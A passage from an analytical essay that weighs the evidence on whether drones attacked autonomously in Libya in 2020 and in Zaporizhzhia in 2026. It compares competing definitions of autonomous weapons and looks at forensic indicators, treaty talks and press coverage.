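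Another reply is that small drones can spread more widely. SIPRI described the early loitering munitions as relatively large, and some larger models are up to four metres long and carry payloads of up to 32 kilograms. The Kargu-2's warhead weighs at most 1.3 kilograms, and Vincent called the drone essentially a consumer quadcopter that dive-bombs its target. According to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, the Harpy was the main loitering munition in service until about 2015, and since then there have been at least 24 models in 16 countries.

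The same article overstates how many of these weapons can attack people by themselves. Bode and Watts counted 14 models with people among their intended targets, and wrote that manufacturers generally describe a human approving each strike. The article cites them for the claim that at least 14 models, besides the Kargu-2, have specifications suggesting they can autonomously target individuals. Israel exported the Harpy to numerous countries, and the Panel recorded it in Libya despite an arms embargo.

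The replies about human targets and image recognition are reasons to call the Libyan attacks new only if a Kargu-2 was in autonomous mode, which nobody has shown. If an operator picked the victims, the attacks resembled those that crews of armed drones had been making for years. The reply about spread doesn't depend on the mode. A small drone advertised as able to select people had reached a civil war despite an embargo, which would be worrying even if its operators flew every attack by hand.

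STM's design was arguably new, whatever happened in Libya, but STM had already revealed it in its advertising. The design's novelty is therefore no reason to treat the Panel's report as a turning point.

### Which weapons count under which definition

Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quote the US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". That definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Their own, similar definition covers machine-based weapons that, when working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. The ICRC describes an autonomous weapon as one that strikes when its surroundings match a target profile.

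Because the first two definitions use the word "can", a weapon with a working autonomous mode counts as an autonomous weapon even while someone is flying it by hand. Lundgren and Wood defend this result with the example of an autonomous armed drone sent out only to take pictures. They think it would be strange for the drone to stop being an autonomous weapon during that flight. The ICRC describes how a weapon functions when it attacks, so its description doesn't cover a Kargu-2 flown by hand.

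"Autonomous" is also ambiguous here. *Slippery Slope* (2021), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, quotes STM as saying that the Kargu could "autonomously fire-and-forget through the entry of target coordinates". If an operator enters the position of a particular truck and the drone flies there and explodes, a person has chosen the target. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that the software searches for and chooses the target.

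| Weapon | US Defense Department | ICRC | Lundgren and Wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kargu-2, flown by hand | Yes, if its autonomous attack mode works | No | Yes, if it has an autonomous attack mode |
| Kargu-2, choosing its own target | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Harpy is an autonomous weapon under all three definitions. If IAI's claims about its use in combat are true, an autonomous attack in Libya would not have been the first use of a new class of weapon. Under the definition in the middle row, the Panel could have been right to call the Kargu-2 a LAWS even if people flew every attack. But if STM's chief executive was right that the drone cannot attack without an operator's decision, the Kargu-2 is not an autonomous weapon under any of these definitions.

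A stricter definition could exclude the Harpy. The think tank CEPA considers it automated rather than autonomous, because it cannot learn or change the rules of its mission. This test probably excludes the Kargu-2 too. STM advertised machine learning, but software can learn to recognise people from pictures before a flight without changing during it. CEPA saw no evidence that anyone had used a fully autonomous, self-learning weapon on the battlefield.

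A definition of autonomous weapons can include an autonomous Kargu-2 and exclude the Harpy only if it mentions the target or the technology, as Kallenborn did with "AI-based". Lundgren and Wood would leave such details out of the basic definition and add them when they matter. The Harpy and an autonomous Kargu-2 would then be different kinds of autonomous weapon.

### The grey zone

McDonald told The Verge that the line between "automated" and "autonomous" had shifted over the decades. UNIDIR doubted that anyone could draw it cleanly. It placed the Kargu-2 in a "fuzzy gray zone" between the two and expected many more weapons to end up there. It said a drone that only locks on to and tracks a target is like a heat-seeking missile, which it did not consider truly autonomous even with no human involved. It also noted that the people who programmed the drones in Libya exercised a form of human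 control.

By that standard the Harpy may not be truly autonomous either, since it follows a signal much as a heat-seeking missile follows heat. UNIDIR's argument therefore weakens both the claim that the first killer robot appeared in Libya and the reply that the Harpy was one already. UNIDIR concluded that nobody should waste time on whether the Kargu-2 counted as autonomous, and that a definition broad enough to cover borderline weapons but specific enough to be useful might be hard to find.

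This is sensible advice for judging a single weapon, because whether a drone can tell a soldier from a farmer matters more than what it is called. But a treaty has to say which weapons it covers. Lundgren and Wood say that a group of government experts in Geneva agreed on wording in 2026 for weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without human intervention. Lundgren and Wood consider this wording far too broad, since it could cover a system that shoots down missiles if the debris might kill someone.

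That wording is not yet law. Deen (2026) reported in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that the review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with no treaty, and that states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Any one state can block the result because the talks work by consensus.

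## What evidence can show that a drone chose its own target

A treaty on autonomous weapons would be hard to enforce if nobody could tell when such a weapon had been used. UNIDIR raised this problem in its commentary on Libya, noting that "an autonomous drone looks just like a non-autonomous one". People watching from the ground could therefore hardly have known whether the Kargu-2s had a link to an operator. Better evidence has to come from the wreck, the software, intercepted radio signals or the people who launched the drone. Ukrainian investigators say they had several of these sources after a Russian drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, but no comparable evidence about Libya is public.

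### Why witnesses and wrecks may not settle it

A soldier under attack can describe a drone's shape and the way it dived, but can't see whether it has a radio link to an operator. So even an honest and careful witness among Haftar's retreating troops could not have supported the Panel's sentence on autonomy.

UNIDIR added that even taking a weapon apart won't always reveal what it can do. Kallenborn explained in 2025 that autonomy depends mostly on code, and is sometimes "just a setting" on a weapon that a person can also fly. STM advertised the Kargu-2 as such a weapon. An intact Kargu-2 from the Libyan desert would contain a radio receiver and a computer for recognising objects, whichever mode it was in when it crashed. To learn the mode, an investigator would need a record of the flight, such as a log or stored video. Military drones may encrypt such data or destroy themselves to protect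 it.

Kallenborn still thought that investigators could often learn something after an attack, and that this was a better approach than monitoring production, the usual method in arms control. Enriching uranium requires centrifuges, which are hard to hide, but making a simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming skills. Hobbyists have built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves. Armies also lose so many drones that investigators have plenty of wrecks to examine.

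Kallenborn thinks a drone that seems unable to receive remote input probably operated autonomously, and a drone without a chip designed for artificial intelligence probably did not. Finding such a chip is much weaker evidence of autonomy, because it may only help the drone home in on a target that a person has picked. Drones reacting faster than a human could, or attacking by the hundreds at once, can also be a clue. Intercepted orders and a country's military doctrine may help too.

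A missing receiver does not by itself show that a drone chose its own target, because the drone might have been flying to coordinates that someone entered before launch. Kallenborn noted that arms controllers have shown little concern about that kind of autonomy. To show that a drone chose its own target, investigators have to establish both that nobody was steering it and that its software was searching for something to attack.

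### What investigators found in Zaporizhzhia

The New York Times reported the Ukrainian findings on 24 August 2026, seven weeks after the strike. The drone was a Molniya, a small, cheap, fixed-wing Russian attack drone. It exploded near a petrol station and killed Oleksii Svirin, 41, Roman Karpii, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

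The newspaper relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that struck the city. Meduza's summary of the article, *NYT* (2026), lists their reasons for thinking the drones were fully autonomous. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.

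These two findings support each other. An operator who steers a drone by camera needs its video, so a drone that transmits nothing can't be steered that way. It could still receive commands, but only with an antenna. Theatrum Belli had treated this kind of evidence as necessary for calling the Libyan drones fully autonomous.

Investigators found that the drones contained the Jetson Orin, a small computer for robotics and computer vision that the American chipmaker Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts said they could view stored images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course. They also said they could tell from the code which kinds of object the developers had trained the system to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

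The code is the most important of these findings. A drone without a receiver could still be flying to fixed coordinates, but such a drone would not need a list of target types. The computer alone would prove little, because both armies had already used machine vision at scale to lock on to targets that an operator had picked. *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), an article on the Norwegian technology site Tu.no, reports that Kateryna Bondar, who researches military AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, considered the computer the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI. That is a much broader claim than saying Russia lets AI choose a target.

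Russia launched the drones in large waves, which is weaker evidence than the missing antennas. Six operators could have flown a group of six drones, and drones on programmed routes could also have arrived in waves.

It is less clear how much of this evidence came from the drone that killed the three people. Meduza says the unencrypted computer came from "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", but according to Tu.no, Ukraine took the data from drones that had not exploded when they hit the ground. Tu.no's version seems more likely, since the fatal drone did explode. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other wrecks, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia computer inside each, but the newspaper did not show the wreck of the fatal drone.

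If Tu.no is right, the investigators inferred what the fatal drone's software was looking for mainly from the software on other Molniyas. That inference is reasonable, because Ukraine had found similar wrecks with a camera and a computer but no antenna before 6 July, and it said Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. The radio silence is more direct evidence because it concerned the fatal drone's own group.

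Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computers were its own. It said it does not sell them in Russia, but resellers offer them widely and it cannot track each one. Nvidia's confirmation covers only the hardware, and the account of the code comes from the Ukrainian side. Meduza, The Insider and Tu.no reported no response from Russia.

### Whether the drone "chose" the people it killed

According to the investigators, the three people the drone killed were not its target, but several headlines gave the impression that it had picked its victims. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026), for example, mentions the choice and the deaths together, so a reader could easily take the three people to be the target.

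As the Ukrainian experts reconstructed it, an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. On the final approach, the software was supposed to find a propane tank there and steer into it. But the drone failed to get around a building near the station, hit a wall and exploded.

So a person chose the petrol station, and the developers chose propane tanks as a type of target. At most, the software chose which tank to hit, and the drone missed it. The three people died because they were near where the drone crashed. Whoever sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city could expect people to be there, and a person made that decision even if software chose the tank.

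It is also uncertain whether the software had selected anything before the crash. The Insider reports that the drone picked a target by itself during the last part of its flight. Investigators could know this from data saved on board, but the published accounts mention no such record of the fatal flight. The investigators may instead have inferred it from how these drones normally work. If the drone hit the wall before it had recognised a tank, the deaths resulted from a navigation failure. The drone would still have killed three people with no human at the controls, but it would not have chosen a target.

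The Molniya and the Harpy both search for objects, though they may kill people nearby. The most alarming claim about the Kargu-2 was that it had selected people as targets. The strike in Zaporizhzhia is not an example of that, even if the Ukrainian account is entirely accurate.

The label "fully autonomous" is also open to question. UNIDIR reasoned, in discussing Libya, that programming a drone for a mission is itself a form of human control, and an operator had sent this one to a particular address. A month after the newspaper's report, the weapons expert Amy McAuliffe wrote more cautiously in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) that both countries had deployed "semi-autonomous" drones and were racing towards fully autonomous ones.

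### The two cases compared

The table lists the public evidence in each case. The entries on Libya come from the UN Panel of Experts' account of the fighting there.

| Evidence | Libya, 2020 | Zaporizhzhia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered and examined weapon | None mentioned in the account of the attacks | Several wrecks, two of them seen by reporters |
| Software or logs | None mentioned | Code and terrain images, as described by Ukrainian experts; no log of the fatal flight mentioned |
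| Proof that no link was in use | None; the Panel wrote only that the weapons did not require one | No antennas on the drones and no radio signals from the group |
| Dated attack | None; at some point between late March and early June | 6 July |
| Identified victims | None | Three, with names and ages |
| Named investigators | A six-member UN panel, which did not name its source on autonomy | Ukrainian officials and experts, mostly unnamed in the accounts by Meduza, The Insider and Tu.no |
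| Investigators' interest in the result | None obvious for the Panel; unknown for its source | Strong, since Ukraine is at war with Russia |

The Ukrainian case is stronger on every row except the last two. The Panel answered to the Security Council and criticised both sides in Libya, while Ukraine benefits when the world sees Russia as reckless and when reports of Western chips in Russian weapons lead to tighter export controls. But the Panel's independence helps little on this question, because its unnamed source may have had as much at stake as any Ukrainian officer.

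Ukraine's interest casts the most doubt on the code, which is also the most important evidence of autonomy. Officials could hardly have faked the deaths or the date, and reporters saw the computers for themselves. An outsider can also easily check whether an intact wreck lacks antennas. An independent examination of the software would remove much of the remaining doubt.

Some of the difference between the two cases comes from who held the ground afterwards. In Zaporizhzhia, the side under attack controlled the city where the drones fell, so its experts could collect the pieces and had good reason to publish what they found. In Libya, the side under attack was retreating. It left any wrecks to the GNA forces, who had received the drones in violation of an embargo and had no reason to show them to anyone. The Panel's members did not reach the country until months later. They also had little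 reason to investigate which mode the drones were in, because they brought up the Kargu-2 to criticise Turkey for sending weapons, as World Politics Review's *The Campaign to Ban ‘Killer Robots’ Just Got a Boost* pointed out.

The lack of physical evidence from Libya is only weak evidence against an autonomous attack, because investigators would probably have found just as little if a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target. It doesn't make such an attack more likely either, and people who say one happened still have to support the claim.

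### What the Ukrainian case changes

The strike in Zaporizhzhia is a better example than Libya of a documented death from an autonomous attack, though it has the gaps described above. It is not evidence about the Kargu-2, however, because it involved a different drone from a different country. The Molniyas had no antennas, so they could attack only without an operator, while the Kargu-2 could attack under an operator's control. Russia let software pick a target in 2026, but that does not show which setting someone used in Libya in 2020.

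News outlets were fairly careful about calling the Ukrainian case a first. Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reported that, according to experts, these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop". Tu.no did not limit its claim to Russia, but did limit it to documented killings of civilians. All three claims could be true even if a Kargu-2 had killed one of Haftar's soldiers by itself in 2020.

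Meduza, The Insider and Tu.no did not mention Libya in their reports on the strike. In May 2025, The Signal still presented the Libyan operation as the first known case of its kind. On 24 August 2026, the day the newspaper published its findings, the heads of the UN and the Red Cross warned in a joint appeal that the world was "dangerously close" to a future in which autonomous weapons could target humans, as Hürriyet Daily News' *World must rein in autonomous weapons* reported. Their wording suggests that such weapons had not yet targeted people, which fits the Ukrainian case, in which the target was a propane tank, but not the boldest claims about Libya.

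Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September that he was "horrified by reports" that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians "last month" (Türk, 2026, *HRC63*). The deaths were in July, and the newspaper reported them in August. Türk was reacting to press coverage and offered no findings from the UN's own investigators. He added that Ukraine had reportedly field-tested such weapons too, and joined calls for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, had already said that Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza wrote that nobody had reported any deaths from those attacks.
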